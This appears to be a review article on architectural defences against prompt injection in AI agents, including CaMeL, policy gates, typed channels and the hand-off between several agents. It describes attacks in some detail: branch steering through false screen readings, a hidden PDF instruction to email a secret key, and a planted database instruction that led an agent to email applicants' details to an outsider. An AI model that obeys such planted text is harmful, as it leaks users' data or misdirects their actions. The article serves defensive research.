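To make the Fides version work, the researchers had to let its planner see the answers to yes-or-no questions. Enough of those answers could reveal the contents of the screen piece by piece, so the researchers limited each run to 70 tool calls and each stored value to five uses.

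### What a false reading can still do

CaMeL with NOVA guarantees control flow, so nothing on the screen can add a step to the plan, but it doesn't guarantee data flow. If a page makes the quarantined model return false information, the interpreter may take the wrong branch or click in the wrong place while following the plan exactly. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

The guarantee is also weaker for clicks than for named tools. An AgentDojo plan without a call to "send email" cannot send an email, but a plan that contains a click can press whatever is at the coordinates it receives. CaMeL's policies could limit the harm if the system could tell what each click would do. The researchers left policies out because they know of no practical way to predict a click's effect on a screen.

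The most serious attacks are still harder to carry out than they are against an ordinary agent. To redirect a payment, an attacker generally needs a user who has asked for one, and then several false readings of the screen that are consistent with one another. Sending the agent to the wrong website is much easier.

Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of catching false readings. One compared the quarantined model's answer with the underlying structure of the page, and the other had a model from a different company check the screenshot. Branch steering got past both. The first check raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second on 3, and using both raised the token count to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

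*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses such leaks with computer-checked proofs. The method compares an agent with an imaginary twin whose model never obeys untrusted text. Information counts as leaked only if an attacker could not also have learned it from the twin. The method comes from research on the Spectre attacks on processors.

Dongol assumes that an attacker can corrupt the quarantined model's answers in a two-model system, and that a corrupted answer may depend on everything the model received with the question, including secrets. Developers should therefore give the quarantined model only what each question requires. If it reads a stranger's email alongside the user's bank statement, and the plan puts its answer into a reply to the stranger, the reply could contain the account number even though the agent followed the plan.

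### What may pass back to the planner

Some tasks do not suit a plan written in advance. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives the example of software engineering, where an agent has to run its code, see what went wrong and change its approach. Some information from the untrusted side then has to reach the model that chooses the actions, and the protection depends on the form of that information.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, would allow summaries. Their design, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, almost reverses the usual roles. A planner with few privileges reads untrusted documents and proposes actions, and a worker with high privileges carries them out. The worker never receives the documents, only labelled and "normalized" summaries or fields extracted from them. A gate between the two, written in ordinary code, checks each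 proposal against a fixed list of actions and a policy.

Suppose a PDF contains a hidden instruction to email a researcher's secret key to a stranger. The planner may propose this, but the gate blocks it because the key is confidential and nobody has approved its release. The gate limits the agent less strictly than CaMeL does, since CaMeL confines the agent to the steps of the user's task. Here, the model that proposes actions has read the attacker's text, so the attacker may be able to trigger any action the policy permits. For example, an agent allowed to email colleagues could send the wrong file to the wrong colleague. Bhattarai and Vu accept that permitted actions can still do harm, and they concede that normalization is imperfect. They propose targets for future tests but report no experiments.

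Whether the summaries are safe depends on what receives them. Ordinary code only stores or sends a summary as data, but a worker that uses a language model could read an instruction in it. This is why the Chromium project holds that models cannot sanitize data. Tidying the format doesn't remove the instruction. Even a 300-character summary of only lowercase letters and spaces has 27^300 possible forms, or about 10^429, and no fixed check can separate the harmless ones from the rest. A model may act on anything it reads, whereas Dangerzone's receiver can accept any grid of pixels because it never acts on what the picture shows.

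Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent searched the database and returned the applications along with a planted instruction, which the coordinator's planner was never shown. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its written request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, so the system leaked the data even though each agent followed its own plan.

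The researchers split each request that one agent sends another into instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and variables, which the receiving planner can use but not read. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the split requests. Every attack that succeeded when agents used CaMeL separately had used the written requests between them. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. Without any of these defences, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the defence, so GPT-5.5's result does not show that it would resist stronger ones.

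Free text can therefore cross the boundary safely if the planner never reads it. If the planner has to read what comes back, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting it to numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer has checked. In the paper's design for a shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. If both run from 0 to 10, a review can produce only 121 different messages, none of them an instruction. The paper also limits how many values can pass at once, because a long series of numbers could spell out text.

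For a programming agent, the same method can return the file, line number and type of a bug, which is much better than nothing but less useful than a good description of the problem. A fake review can also still give a bad product a rating of 10. Jacob and colleagues leave such deception out of scope because it does not change the agent's task, but the user may end up with the bad product.
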